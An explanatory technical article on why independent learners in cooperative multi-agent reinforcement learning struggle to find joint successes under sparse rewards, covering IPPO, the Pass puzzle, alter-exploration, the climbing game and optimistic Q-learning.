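# Coordinated exploration by independent learners in cooperative reinforcement learning with sparse rewards

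## Independent learners, a common reward and rare success

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours the actions that led to more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment. In the cooperative case, every agent receives the same reward. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024) lists traffic signal control, power dispatch and robot control among the applications.

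In some cooperative tasks the reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero except on rare events, usually the completion of the whole task. If completion needs two agents to do the right things in the right order, agents that act at random will almost never complete the task. Until they do, they can't learn from the reward which actions helped. This is harder for independent learners, each of which updates its own behaviour from its own observations, its own actions and the common reward, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Researchers who study coordinated exploration look for ways in which such agents can search together for a success that none of them could reach alone.

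### The cooperative setting

Researchers usually write the problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The version here is close to the one in Amato (2024), *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It has $n$ agents and a set of states. A state $s$ is the complete true situation, which no single agent need see. At each time step, agent $i$ has a local observation $o_i$ and picks an action $a_i$. Together, these actions form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The environment then moves from $s$ to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ and gives the whole team one reward, $r = R(s, \mathbf{a})$. The new state and the reward depend on every agent's action, but each agent records only its own.

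Agent $i$ acts by its policy $\pi_i$, which assigns a probability to each action. Strictly, the policy should take as input the agent's history $h_i$, meaning all its observations and actions so far, because one observation may not be enough to tell two situations apart. Many papers simplify this to the current observation. The team's aim is to maximise the expected discounted return,

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

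where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The effect matters for sparse rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 100 that arrives after 300 steps is worth only about 5 at the start.

Finding the best set of policies is very hard even in theory. If every agent saw the full state, the team could be treated as one agent with a large set of actions. When agents have only local observations, the number of joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the length of the task. According to Amato's text, solving this problem exactly is NEXP-complete, a far harder complexity class than that of the fully observed problem. Practical methods therefore learn approximate policies from samples.

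### What an independent learner estimates

Independent learners ignore that their teammates are also learning, so each agent can run its own copy of any single-agent algorithm. Two algorithms appear throughout this literature.

In independent Q-learning, each agent keeps a number $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ for each of its own actions. It estimates the discounted return that follows if the agent takes $a_i$ after history $h_i$ and chooses its best-looking actions from then on. After every step the agent moves the estimate a little towards what it has just experienced:

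$$Q_i^{\text{new}}(h_i, a_i) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i^{\text{old}}(h_i, a_i) + \alpha\, y, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i^{\text{old}}(h_i', b),$$

where $\alpha$, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1, $h_i'$ is the history one step later, and $b$ runs over the actions open to the agent there. The target $y$ is thus the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action. The agent usually explores by the epsilon-greedy rule: it takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it takes a random one. Since $r$ depends on everybody's actions, the estimate is an average over whatever the teammates happened to be doing when agent $i$ took that action. It also cannot record which combinations work. If two agents must both go left or both go right, each may correctly rate left and right as equally good, and they can still choose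 differently.

Independent proximal policy optimisation, or IPPO, learns the policy directly. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, gave each agent a value function $V_i(o_i)$, which predicts the return from the agent's own observation. From it the agent computes an advantage $\hat{A}_i$, which measures how much better an action turned out than predicted. In its simplest form this is $r + \gamma V_i(o_i') - V_i(o_i)$, with $r$ again the team reward. The agent then adjusts its policy to maximise

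$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_i \hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-c, 1+c)\,\hat{A}_i\right)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i \mid o_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i \mid o_i)}.$$

The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Clipping removes any gain from changing an action's probability a lot in one update. With $c = 0.2$, the value used in the 2020 paper, raising an action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value doesn't improve the objective any further. IPPO explores by sampling actions from its own policy, which is known as stochastic-policy exploration, so it needs no separate exploration rule.

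Both algorithms come from theory that assumes a stationary environment, one whose rules stay fixed. For an independent learner they do not. The survey by Jiang and colleagues writes the transition probabilities that agent $i$ faces as

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\, \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s),$$

where the subscript $-i$ means "all agents except $i$". The world's own rule $P$ is constant, but the teammates' policies $\pi_{-i}$ sit inside the sum, and they change with every update. Suppose one robot pushes at a door that gives way only if a second robot pulls a lever at the same moment. While the second robot pulls the lever one time in ten, pushing works one time in ten. Once it has learned to pull nine times in ten, the same push in the same place works nine times in ten. Nothing in the first robot's own data explains the change.

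Independent Q-learning therefore loses the convergence guarantee that Q-learning has for a single agent. Amato reports a better result for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes IPPO: if all agents run the same basic algorithm and update at the same time on data from the same episodes, their separate updates add up to the update a central learner would make, and the team converges to a local optimum. When the reward is sparse, however, that local optimum may be a team that never earns the reward. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that clipping in IPPO reduces the effect of teammates' changing policies. Without clipping, IPPO did poorly on all six StarCraft battle maps they used for that test. Teammates' exploratory actions add a further distortion.

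### Parameter sharing and centralised training

Many systems called "independent" relax the definition by using a single neural network as every agent's policy, which is known as parameter sharing. The network learns from all the agents' data, so a team of eight collects eight times as much experience per step as one agent would, and a lucky discovery by one agent changes the behaviour of all. Agents can still act differently because they observe different things and because designers often add an agent's index to its input.

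Agents that fully share a network often collapse into uniform behaviour, according to *Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026). *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that sharing makes better use of samples but risks suppressing differences between agents.

Parameter sharing is so common that it is easy to overlook. The 2020 IPPO paper used one policy network and one value network for all agents. Amato therefore describes the standard versions of IPPO, including those behind its impressive results, as "not technically decentralized", and counts parameter sharing as a form of centralised training. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agents share their parameters and the buffer of past experience they learn from. By contrast, *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) describes a version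 in which each agent has its own policy and value function. Two papers may therefore both report results for "IPPO" even though their learners had very different amounts of data.

Centralised training in the narrower sense gives the learning algorithm other agents' observations, their actions or the full state, although each agent later acts on its own observations alone. MAPPO, a relative of IPPO, is a typical example, with a value function that uses information from the whole team. This information lets the algorithm evaluate an agent's action given what the others were doing, so a teammate's change of policy no longer appears as an unexplained change in the environment. Designers can discard the central value function after training, because agents need only their policies to act.

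According to Amato, methods with a central value function are equivalent in theory to independent methods under mild assumptions, and in practice they often perform similarly and sometimes worse, partly because a value function over all agents' observations is harder to learn.

There are also situations in which centralised training is simply not available:

- Agents with different owners, such as delivery robots from rival firms, may have no common place to pool their data. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) points to the need for central infrastructure as an obstacle in fully distributed settings and where privacy is critical.
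- Agents with different bodies have different sensors and actions, so one network does not fit them naturally, though researchers have found ways to make it work.
- Joint observations and actions multiply with the size of the team, and a central module may stop working when the number of agents changes.
- Agents that must learn on the job, with no simulator to train in beforehand, can use only what each of them observes.

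However, developers often train in a simulator or a laboratory, where they can easily read the full state, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that decentralised policies need not come from decentralised learning. Anyone with such a simulator has little reason to restrict themselves to independent learning. The case for independent learners therefore rests on the settings listed above.

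### Three information conditions

What agents exchange matters more than what a method calls itself. Three conditions cover the methods in this field.

| Condition | Exchanged during training | Exchanged when acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | Nothing | Nothing | Independent Q-learning; IPPO with separate networks |
| One number in training | One number per agent per time step | Nothing | MACE |
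| Centralised training | Observations, actions, the full state or network parameters | Nothing | MAPPO; IPPO with a shared network |

The survey by Jiang, Su and Lu uses a strict no-exchange condition, under which agents may not share actions, experiences or network parameters during or after training. Most methods that meet this condition still assume that all agents run the same algorithm and update in step, which someone must arrange beforehand. Agents may also agree on their random seeds in advance. Amato places such arrangements in a grey area between decentralised and centralised training.

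The middle condition comes from *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (Jiang, Ding and Lu, 2024), which introduced MACE (Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration). In MACE, each agent has its own network and, at every training step, sends its teammates one floating-point number. This number is the agent's local novelty, which measures how rarely it has met its current observation. It doesn't show where the agent is or what it did.

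Sharing this novelty signal is communication, so a method that uses it is communication-free only when the agents act. The paper's title includes the word "decentralized", but the text describes the method as distinct from both centralised training and fully decentralised learning. The signal must reach every teammate, so training needs a channel between each pair of agents. How much communication is reduced by sending one number instead of a full observation depends on the task. An observation has 38 numbers in the cooking game Overcooked, one of the paper's test environments, and three in the paper's simplest grid puzzle.

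A few papers use "fully decentralised" for another arrangement, in which agents communicate with their neighbours both during training and while acting. Amato prefers to call these methods distributed or networked, and they fall outside all three conditions.

### The Pass puzzle

A small grid puzzle called Pass illustrates the problem. It appeared in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), and later papers have reused it, including *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) and the MACE paper. Two agents start in the left half of a 30 by 30 grid. A wall with one door separates them from the right half, the target room. Each half contains a switch, and the door is open only while an agent stands on one of the two switches. The team gets its reward only when both agents are in the target room, and an episode lasts at most 300 steps.

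The versions differ in what the agents observe. In the 2019 original, the reward is 1000, each agent can see the other's position, and training is centralised. In the MACE version, each agent receives a reward of 100 and observes its own two coordinates and whether the door is open, but not its teammate. It can move up, down, left or right. A result on the original is therefore no evidence about the harder MACE version, on which IPPO fails without an exploration aid.

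The solution takes four steps:

1. One agent, call it A, walks to the switch in the left half and holds it. The door opens.
2. The other agent, B, walks through the door while A stays behind.
3. B finds the switch in the right half and holds it. A is now free to leave its own switch, because B keeps the door open.
4. A walks through the door. Both agents are in the target room, and the reward arrives for the first time.

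The agents receive no reward before the last step. While A holds the left switch, it also sees nothing new, because it is standing still in a room it has already explored. Only B benefits, since it can now enter cells it has never visited. In the MACE version, B observes only that the door has opened and cannot tell why. Later the roles reverse, and B must hold a switch for A.

In the MACE paper, Jiang and colleagues define coordinated exploration in a way that fits this pattern. Agents either help one another achieve novel observations or cooperate to reach novel states together. Steps 1 and 2 are examples of helping, since A's position lets B reach new ground. The final position, with both agents on the far side, is a novel state reached together. Two agents that each searched the left room thoroughly, but never held the switch while the other stood at the door, would have explored without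 coordinating.

Amato observes that some cooperative tasks need agents with very similar policies and others need agents that behave differently, and that exploration has to strike the right balance while keeping each policy decentralised. In Pass, the agents must behave differently at every stage. If both learn to stay at the switch, the door opens but neither agent goes through it.

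## Why random individual exploration rarely finds joint solutions

Pass gives a reward only at the last of its four steps, so agents must find their first success through exploration, and most independent learners explore at random. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier decentralised methods used the epsilon-greedy rule or sampled from each agent's own policy, without trying to coordinate the agents. A few multiplications give the probability that either rule produces a joint success.

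### The odds of a joint sequence

An agent with $|A|$ actions that follows the epsilon-greedy rule chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/|A| & \text{if } a \text{ is the greedy action,} \\ \varepsilon/|A| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The random draw can also land on the greedy action, the one the agent rates best, which adds $\varepsilon/|A|$ to that action's probability. With five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the greedy action has probability 0.92 and each other action has probability $0.1/5 = 0.02$. Before the first reward, the ratings don't show which actions are better. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual convention of breaking ties in favor of the action with the lowest index. An agent whose ratings are all still zero therefore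 repeats one arbitrary action on 92 steps out of 100, on average.

Suppose two agents must each take a particular non-greedy action at the same step, and each does so independently with probability 0.02. Both do so with probability $0.02^2 = 0.0004$, or about once in 2,500 steps. On the grid puzzles, Jiang and colleagues ran 128 copies of the environment for 300 steps between updates. In those 38,400 steps, the two actions would coincide about 15 times. But if the agents must do this three times in a row, the probability falls to $0.0004^3$, about 6 in 100 billion, and they would succeed about once every 400,000 updates at the same batch size.

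In general, let $n$ agents have to carry out a sequence of $k$ steps, with one particular action required of each agent at each step. Of these $nk$ actions, let $m$ be non-greedy. The probability of the whole sequence is

$$p = \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}\right)^{m} \left(1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}\right)^{nk-m},$$

and the agents need $1/p$ attempts on average. If they choose uniformly at random, which is the case $\varepsilon = 1$, this becomes $p = |A|^{-nk}$. The size of the team and the length of the sequence multiply each other in the exponent, so doubling the team costs as much as doubling the sequence.

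Designers often start with $\varepsilon$ near 1 and lower it during training. At $\varepsilon = 1$, two agents have a 1 in 15,625 chance of completing the three-step sequence, a million times higher than at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They are therefore most likely to find the sequence early in training, and if the schedule lowers $\varepsilon$ before they do, they are very unlikely to find it later.

When agents explore by sampling from stochastic policies, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities that their policies assign to each required action. A new policy is usually close to uniform, so an agent with five actions, one of which is to stand still, stands still for ten steps with probability of roughly $(1/5)^{10}$, or about once in ten million attempts. In Overcooked, which has six actions including staying put, the probability is about once in 60 million. These figures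 cover only the agent that holds the door, and its partner must also walk through in the meantime.

An epsilon-greedy agent can hold still more easily, but only if standing still is already its greedy action. In that case, it stays still for ten steps in 43% of attempts. Otherwise, its chance is about $10^{-17}$. However, an agent that favours standing still everywhere is unlikely to reach the switch.

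The formula gives the probability of one exact sequence, but many sequences solve a real task, since an agent can reach a switch by any route and at many times. For Pass, a better estimate uses the agents' positions. Each half of the grid has about 450 cells. Suppose that two randomly moving agents are each equally likely to be in any cell of the left half. At any given step, a given agent is on the switch with probability 1/450, and the other is in front of the door and moves through it with probability $1/450 \times 1/4$. Either agent can be the one on the switch, so a crossing happens about once in 405,000 steps, or 1,350 episodes. The agent that crossed must then be on the right-hand switch when the other walks through the door. With 150 steps left on average, that happens in about one of 5,400 such episodes. Multiplying the two gives one success in roughly seven million episodes, or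 two billion steps. This estimate is rough and probably optimistic, because the agents need part of each episode to spread out.

In *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained epsilon-greedy Q-learners for 3 million steps on Pass and on two similar puzzles, and the agents never earned the reward. One of the puzzles, Secret-Room, has a large room with doors to three small ones. After 1.5 million steps, the agents were still spending most of their time in the large room.

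Finding a joint solution once may not be enough for the agents to learn it. When a learner fits its value estimates to past experience, each joint action affects the fit in proportion to how often the agents sampled it, so a success that appears once among hundreds of thousands of failures barely changes the estimates. Zhang and colleagues derive this weighting for methods that combine the agents' estimates into one team value during training.

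No exploration method can avoid this difficulty when only the exact sequence of actions gives any sign of progress. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove a worst-case result for a single agent with $|A|$ actions and $T$ steps. If only one of the $|A|^T$ possible sequences earns a reward, any learning algorithm may have to try about half of them. A team of $n$ agents that acts as one agent has $|A|^n$ joint actions and therefore $|A|^{nT}$ sequences, the same exponent as before.

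Pass is much easier than that. Two agents on 900 cells can occupy about 810,000 pairs of positions, and a systematic search could visit them all in far fewer than two billion steps. The agents can also detect when they enter a new cell or when a door opens, but random exploration neither searches systematically nor uses these signals.

### Undirected noise spreads slowly

Random action noise is independent from one step to the next, so an agent that has just moved right is as likely to move back as to carry on. It therefore performs a random walk, and on an open grid its typical distance from the start grows as the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps it is about 10 cells away, and after 300 steps, a full episode of Pass, about 17.

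Random exploration becomes much less efficient when mistakes undo progress. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) discusses a chain of $n+1$ states with two actions in each, one leading to the next state and the other back to the start. An agent that knows which actions lead forward reaches the end in $n$ steps, whereas the number of steps a random agent needs grows as $2^n$. For $n = 20$, a random agent needs about two million steps on average. Epsilon-greedy exploration is no better in such tasks and probably worse, because the greedy action may be the one that leads back. Liu and Brunskill see the same "trapdoor" structure in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player returns to the starting point after dying.

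Pass partly shares this structure. The door closes when the agent on the switch leaves it, and both agents return to the start after 300 steps. Partial progress, such as getting one agent into the right-hand room, is lost unless the agents complete the task in time.

In a second chain, described by Roy, Barde and colleagues (2019) in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, two agents act as the wheels of a vehicle. Each chooses left or right at every step, and the vehicle moves only if they choose the same direction. The agents receive a reward of −1 at every step until the vehicle reaches the end of the chain. If both choose at random, they disagree half of the time and stay where they are, so on average they need twice as many steps as a single random walker to cover the same distance.

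The researchers then inserted a fixed module that takes both agents' choices as input and changes the second agent's two options to "do the same as the first agent" and "do the opposite". Simple Q-learners learned much faster this way, because the second agent could now tell in advance whether the vehicle would move. The experiment measures how much coordinated search helps, but independent learners couldn't use this method because the module amounts to communication while acting.

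### Independent draws cannot agree

The disagreement between the wheels comes from a general limit. If agents draw their actions independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities:

$$\pi(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i).$$

Suppose two agents should explore by choosing $(a,a)$ half the time and $(b,b)$ the other half. If agent 1 chooses $a$ with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$, they mismatch with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, which is one half when $p = q = 1/2$. This probability is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are both 0 or both 1, and then the agents try only one of the two options. Independent agents therefore can't keep trying both options without sometimes mismatching.

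This restricts exploration more than final behaviour. Once the team knows that $(a,a)$ is best, each agent can always choose $a$. The limit also applies only to the randomness that remains in the agents' choices given their observations. If both agents can see the same signal, such as a door opening, they can correlate their actions by making them depend on it. Agents that have agreed on their random seeds can also coordinate their random exploration.

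Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *MESA*, work out the price of independence in a small game. Two agents each choose one of $U$ actions. If both choose action 0, the reward is 1. If neither does, it is $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number. If only one of them chooses action 0, it is zero. The best joint action is thus a single combination among $U^2$, next to a large set of combinations that are almost as good, and an agent that tries action 0 alone is punished for it. The researchers analyse how many steps a simple model of the joint reward needs before it ranks the best combination first:

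| Exploration rule | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Both agents choose uniformly at random | At least of order $U^2/\delta$ |
| Epsilon-greedy with fixed $\varepsilon$ | At least of order $U^2/(\delta\varepsilon)$ |
| Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 1/t$ at step $t$ | At least exponential in $U^2/\delta$ |
| Both agents always choose the same random action | A constant number |

With ten actions each and $\delta = 0.1$, $U^2/\delta$ is 1,000. The last rule avoids every combination with zero reward. Independent random draws cannot reproduce it, because two uniform draws from ten actions match only one time in ten.

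The rule works because someone knew that the best combination was for both agents to take the same action. If the best choice had been for one agent to take action 0 and the other action 1, the rule would never have found it. The model also learns from both agents' actions, so its training is centralised.

### What an entropy bonus does and does not add

Policy-gradient methods such as IPPO usually include an incentive to keep exploring. The learner adds to its objective a small multiple of the policy's entropy,

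$$H(\pi_i) = -\sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \pi_i(a),$$

which is largest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the agent always takes the same one. The bonus stops the policy from settling on one action too early.

An entropy bonus on each agent's policy does nothing to align the agents' actions. Suppose one pair of agents flips two separate coins to choose between $a$ and $b$, while another pair shares one coin and always matches. In both pairs, each agent chooses $a$ half of the time, so each has an entropy of $\log 2$ and receives the same bonus. A bonus on the entropy of the joint action would even favour the separate coins, because their joint entropy is $2 \log 2$, compared with $\log 2$ for the shared coin.

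Without rewards, the rest of the objective offers no guidance. The policy gradient weights each action by its advantage, which depends on the reward and on the value function's predictions. If every reward and every prediction is zero, all advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. In practice, a new value network makes small random predictions, so each advantage is a difference between two errors. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also normalise the advantages by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This is sensible when there is a signal, but without one it magnifies the errors to the size of a real signal. The policy then drifts in directions unrelated to the task, while the entropy bonus pulls it back towards uniform. At best, the team is as likely to find a joint solution as it would be by playing uniformly at random.

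Jiang and colleagues gave their IPPO baseline an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.05, and it still failed on all three of their grid puzzles. MAPPO, which uses a central value function, also failed on all three. Roy and colleagues point out that a central value function can steer agents towards a joint success only after they have found one by chance.

When actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, the exploration noise usually follows a bell curve, which can narrow around the wrong action. In *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Balim and Li (2026) construct a game that penalizes each agent more the further its action is from 0. Narrow peaks of reward around −0.5 and 0.5 slightly outweigh the penalty. An action near −0.5 also has a small chance, at most 1 in 200, of completing that agent's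 part of the team's goal. The team reaches the goal only if all agents complete their parts in the same step.

A bell curve can't put high probability on both peaks without also covering the middle. The researchers prove that a policy centred on 0 stays there and narrows with every update, so each agent has a probability of at most 0.45 of ever completing its part during training. For $n$ agents, the probability of reaching the goal is at most $0.45^n$, which is about 20% for two agents and less than 2% for five. The 0.45 bound depends on the batch size, learning rate and starting noise that they assume. In their two-agent simulation, agents whose policies could take any shape put probability on several peaks at once and found the goal.

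### Independent PPO in StarCraft

Results on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) seem to contradict this. Each agent controls one unit in a small battle, and a team of eight has to coordinate its movements and fire. Yet IPPO, which explores only by sampling actions, matched or beat methods with centralised training on several maps.

The usual SMAC reward explains much of the success. It rewards the team at every step for damaging the enemy and gives extra reward for each kill and for winning. Liu and colleagues describe it as carefully hand-crafted. An agent that happens to fire at an enemy in range gets some reward immediately, whatever its teammates are doing, so the team can learn to fight one piece at a time. In terms of the earlier formula, if each of $k$ joint steps has its own reward, random search needs about $k|A|^n$ attempts instead of $|A|^{nk}$. With five actions, two agents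 and three steps, that is 75 attempts instead of 15,625.

Liu and colleagues tested QMIX, a method with centralised training and epsilon-greedy exploration, under two kinds of reward. On a map with three soldiers on each side, it won 97.9% of battles with the usual reward and none when the agents were rewarded only for the outcome of the battle. Similarly, on a map with two soldiers against one stronger enemy, IPPO wins every battle with the usual reward but fails when rewarded only for winning. To win on that map, one soldier runs while the other shoots, and the two swap roles when the enemy changes its target.

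Schroeder de Witt and colleagues caution against reading too much into their result. They found that IPPO can still settle on an inferior joint action in a simple game with penalties for miscoordination, and they conclude that the SMAC maps don't contain this obstacle. They suggest that because a battle lasts many steps, the team can split a difficult simultaneous decision into a series of easier ones. Their agents also had the advantage of a shared network.

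### When simple noise is enough

Random exploration works in many single-agent tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues examined 155 such tasks from common benchmarks, including Atari games and grid puzzles, and computed the value of every action assuming the agent acted randomly from then on. In about two-thirds of the tasks, an agent that always picked the action with the highest value would play optimally. PPO, the single-agent algorithm behind IPPO, solved 80 of the 104 tasks with this property and only 15 of the 51 without it.

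They explain this with a quantity called the effective horizon. It is defined using an algorithm that tries every sequence of the next few actions and judges each sequence by playing randomly to the end of the episode. The effective horizon combines the number of steps the algorithm must search exhaustively with the number of random playouts it needs to judge the sequences reliably. The experience needed for learning grows exponentially with the effective horizon, which is often much smaller than the length of the task. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends this explanation to environments with chance events.

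This account also explains the difficulty in Pass. If only one random episode in seven million succeeds, nearly all playouts return zero whatever the agent did first, so the algorithm needs millions of playouts to tell a good first move from a bad one. Rewards for intermediate steps shorten the effective horizon because random play can then earn some reward.

How long random exploration takes also depends on the layout of the environment. Liu and Brunskill prove that if every move can be reversed with the same probability, as in most grid worlds, the number of steps a random walk needs to cover a task grows polynomially with the task's size, not exponentially. They argue that the Atari game Pong approximately satisfies this condition, which may be why epsilon-greedy agents learn it easily. For a team, however, even polynomial growth can require a very large number of steps, since the number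 of joint positions multiplies with every added agent.

Independent random exploration can also find a joint success that takes only one step. Liu and colleagues calculate how long two agents need to try every combination of their actions at least once. If they agree at each step on the combination they have tried least, they cover 25 combinations in 25 steps. If each chooses at random, they need about 95 steps on average, or about four times as many. For 100 combinations, the factor is about five. The delay becomes prohibitive when the agents have to choose the right actions together by chance over many steps, with no reward until the end.

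## How a teammate's exploration distorts what an agent learns

Once the agents find a joint success through random actions, they must repeat it. Continued exploration makes this harder, because each agent's exploratory actions change the reward that all the others receive. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) call this the alter-exploration problem in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*.

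### Global exploration

Matignon and colleagues measure this noise by global exploration, the probability that at least one agent in the team explores at a given step. If each of $n$ agents explores independently with probability $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\psi = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a single agent explores on average once every 20 steps. In a team of eight, at least one agent explores on about a third of steps, since $\psi = 1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$. An exploring agent draws its action at random and may draw the greedy one, so with five actions per agent, at least one agent takes a non-greedy action on about 28% of steps.

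To hold global exploration at 10%, a team of eight must lower $\varepsilon$ to about 0.013. On a task with 270 agents, Matignon and colleagues set it to 0.0005, so each agent explores once every 2,000 steps on average. Lowering $\varepsilon$ protects what the agents have learned, but it also makes new joint successes much rarer.

### How one random action spoils another agent's estimate

Suppose eight agents must lift a load together. Each can lift, call the lift off, or take one of three other actions. If all eight lift, the team receives 11. If anyone calls it off, the team receives 5. Otherwise, the load falls and the team receives −30.

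The agents have learned to lift, and each rates lifting at 11. Things can then go wrong as follows, with a learning rate of 0.1:

1. One agent explores and lets go. The team receives −30.
2. The other seven were lifting, so they lower their estimate of lifting from 11 to 6.9.
3. Another agent explores at the next step, and the load falls again. An agent that lifted both times now rates lifting at 3.2.
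4. That agent knows that calling off pays 5, so it switches.
5. The team now receives 5 whatever the other agents do, and nothing in the reward leads them back to lifting.

This can happen without bad luck. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, lifting earns an average reward of 9.7 in a team of two but only 3.2 in a team of eight, because a larger team is more likely to include someone who does something else. With seven or more agents, a learner that averages its rewards will prefer to call off the lift. The best joint action is still worth 11, but the agents' own exploration keeps them from learning this.

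An agent can't simply ignore the penalties, because it can't tell from its own data whether a teammate was exploring, a teammate has permanently changed its policy, or the environment is random.

To reduce this distortion, designers often lower exploration during training, but the result depends heavily on the schedule. Matignon and colleagues tested independent Q-learning on a game with two equally good joint actions and a penalty of −100 for mixing them. The agents explored by a softmax rule, which favours higher-rated actions more strongly as a "temperature" falls. The share of runs that ended on a best joint action was 62% when the temperature shrank by 1% per round, 97% at 0.3% and 73% at 0.2%. Agents could also agree to explore at the same time, which the next section covers.

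### The climbing game

Even two agents and nine joint actions are enough to cause trouble. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced the climbing game, and *QSIM* (2026) still uses a version of it as a test. Both agents choose at the same moment and receive the same payoff:

| | Agent 2 plays $a$ | Agent 2 plays $b$ | Agent 2 plays $c$ |
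|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays $a$** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays $b$** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays $c$** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is $(a,a)$. Early in training, however, agent 2 chooses more or less uniformly at random, and agent 1 then sees these averages:

$$Q_1(a) = \frac{11-30+0}{3} = -6.33, \qquad Q_1(b) = \frac{-30+7+6}{3} = -5.67, \qquad Q_1(c) = \frac{0+0+5}{3} = 1.67.$$

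The action needed for the best outcome, $a$, has the lowest average payoff. The same problem affects IPPO. The average payoff over all nine cells is −3.44, so against a random partner $a$ has an advantage of −2.9 and $c$ has +5.1, and the update makes $c$ more likely.

*SCC-rFMQ Learning in Cooperative Markov Games with Continuous Actions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes what happens next. Once agent 2 mostly plays $c$, agent 1 does best with $b$, for a reward of 6. Agent 2 then does best with $b$ as well, which brings the pair to $(b,b)$ and a reward of 7. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. Trying $a$ from there brings a penalty of 30, so the agents stay.

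Matignon and colleagues describe the trap with the idea of a shadowed equilibrium. Let $U(\pi)$ be the expected return of joint policy $\pi$. A policy $\hat\pi$ shadows an equilibrium $\bar\pi$ if some agent $i$ has a deviation $\pi_i$ such that

$$U(\pi_i, \bar\pi_{-i}) < \min_{j,\,\pi_j} U(\pi_j, \hat\pi_{-j}).$$

A joint policy $\hat\pi$ shadows an equilibrium when the worst result of one agent deviating from the equilibrium is lower than any result of one agent deviating from $\hat\pi$. In the climbing game, the payoff can fall to $-30$ if one agent deviates from $(a,a)$ or $(b,b)$, but no lower than 0 if one agent deviates from $(c,c)$. So $(c,c)$ shadows both equilibria, although it is not an equilibrium itself.

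Other papers call the resulting failure relative over-generalisation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) connects it with an older distinction in game theory between the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which gives every agent its highest payoff, and the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is the safer choice for an agent unsure what its partner will do. Independent learners that explore tend towards the risk-dominant equilibrium under a wide range of conditions, even though their interests never conflict.

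An agent that kept a separate value for every joint action would avoid this averaging, but it would have to see its teammates' actions and store a much larger table. Seven agents with six actions each need 42 values per state if they learn independently and $6^7 = 279{,}936$ if they record joint actions. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) tested joint values on simulated predators. Acting on the best joint action helped them on a 5 by 5 grid with fast prey but slowed them on an 8 by 8 grid. The paper suggests that the team had tried too little of the larger table, and that untried joint actions look best.

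### Optimistic Q-learning

Independent learners can instead change how they treat bad news. In 2000, Lauer and Riedmiller proposed distributed Q-learning, in which an agent assumes that its teammates will eventually play their best replies and ignores every result that is worse than its current estimate:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\left\{Q_i(s,a_i),\; r + \gamma \max_b Q_i(s',b)\right\}.$$

Here $s$ is the full state, which the theory assumes every agent can see. Estimates start at the lowest possible reward and can only rise. In the climbing game, agent 1 ends up rating $a$ at 11, $b$ at 7 and $c$ at 5, however often its partner explores. Each agent also keeps its current action as long as that action is among its best-rated, which stops agents from combining parts of two equally good solutions.

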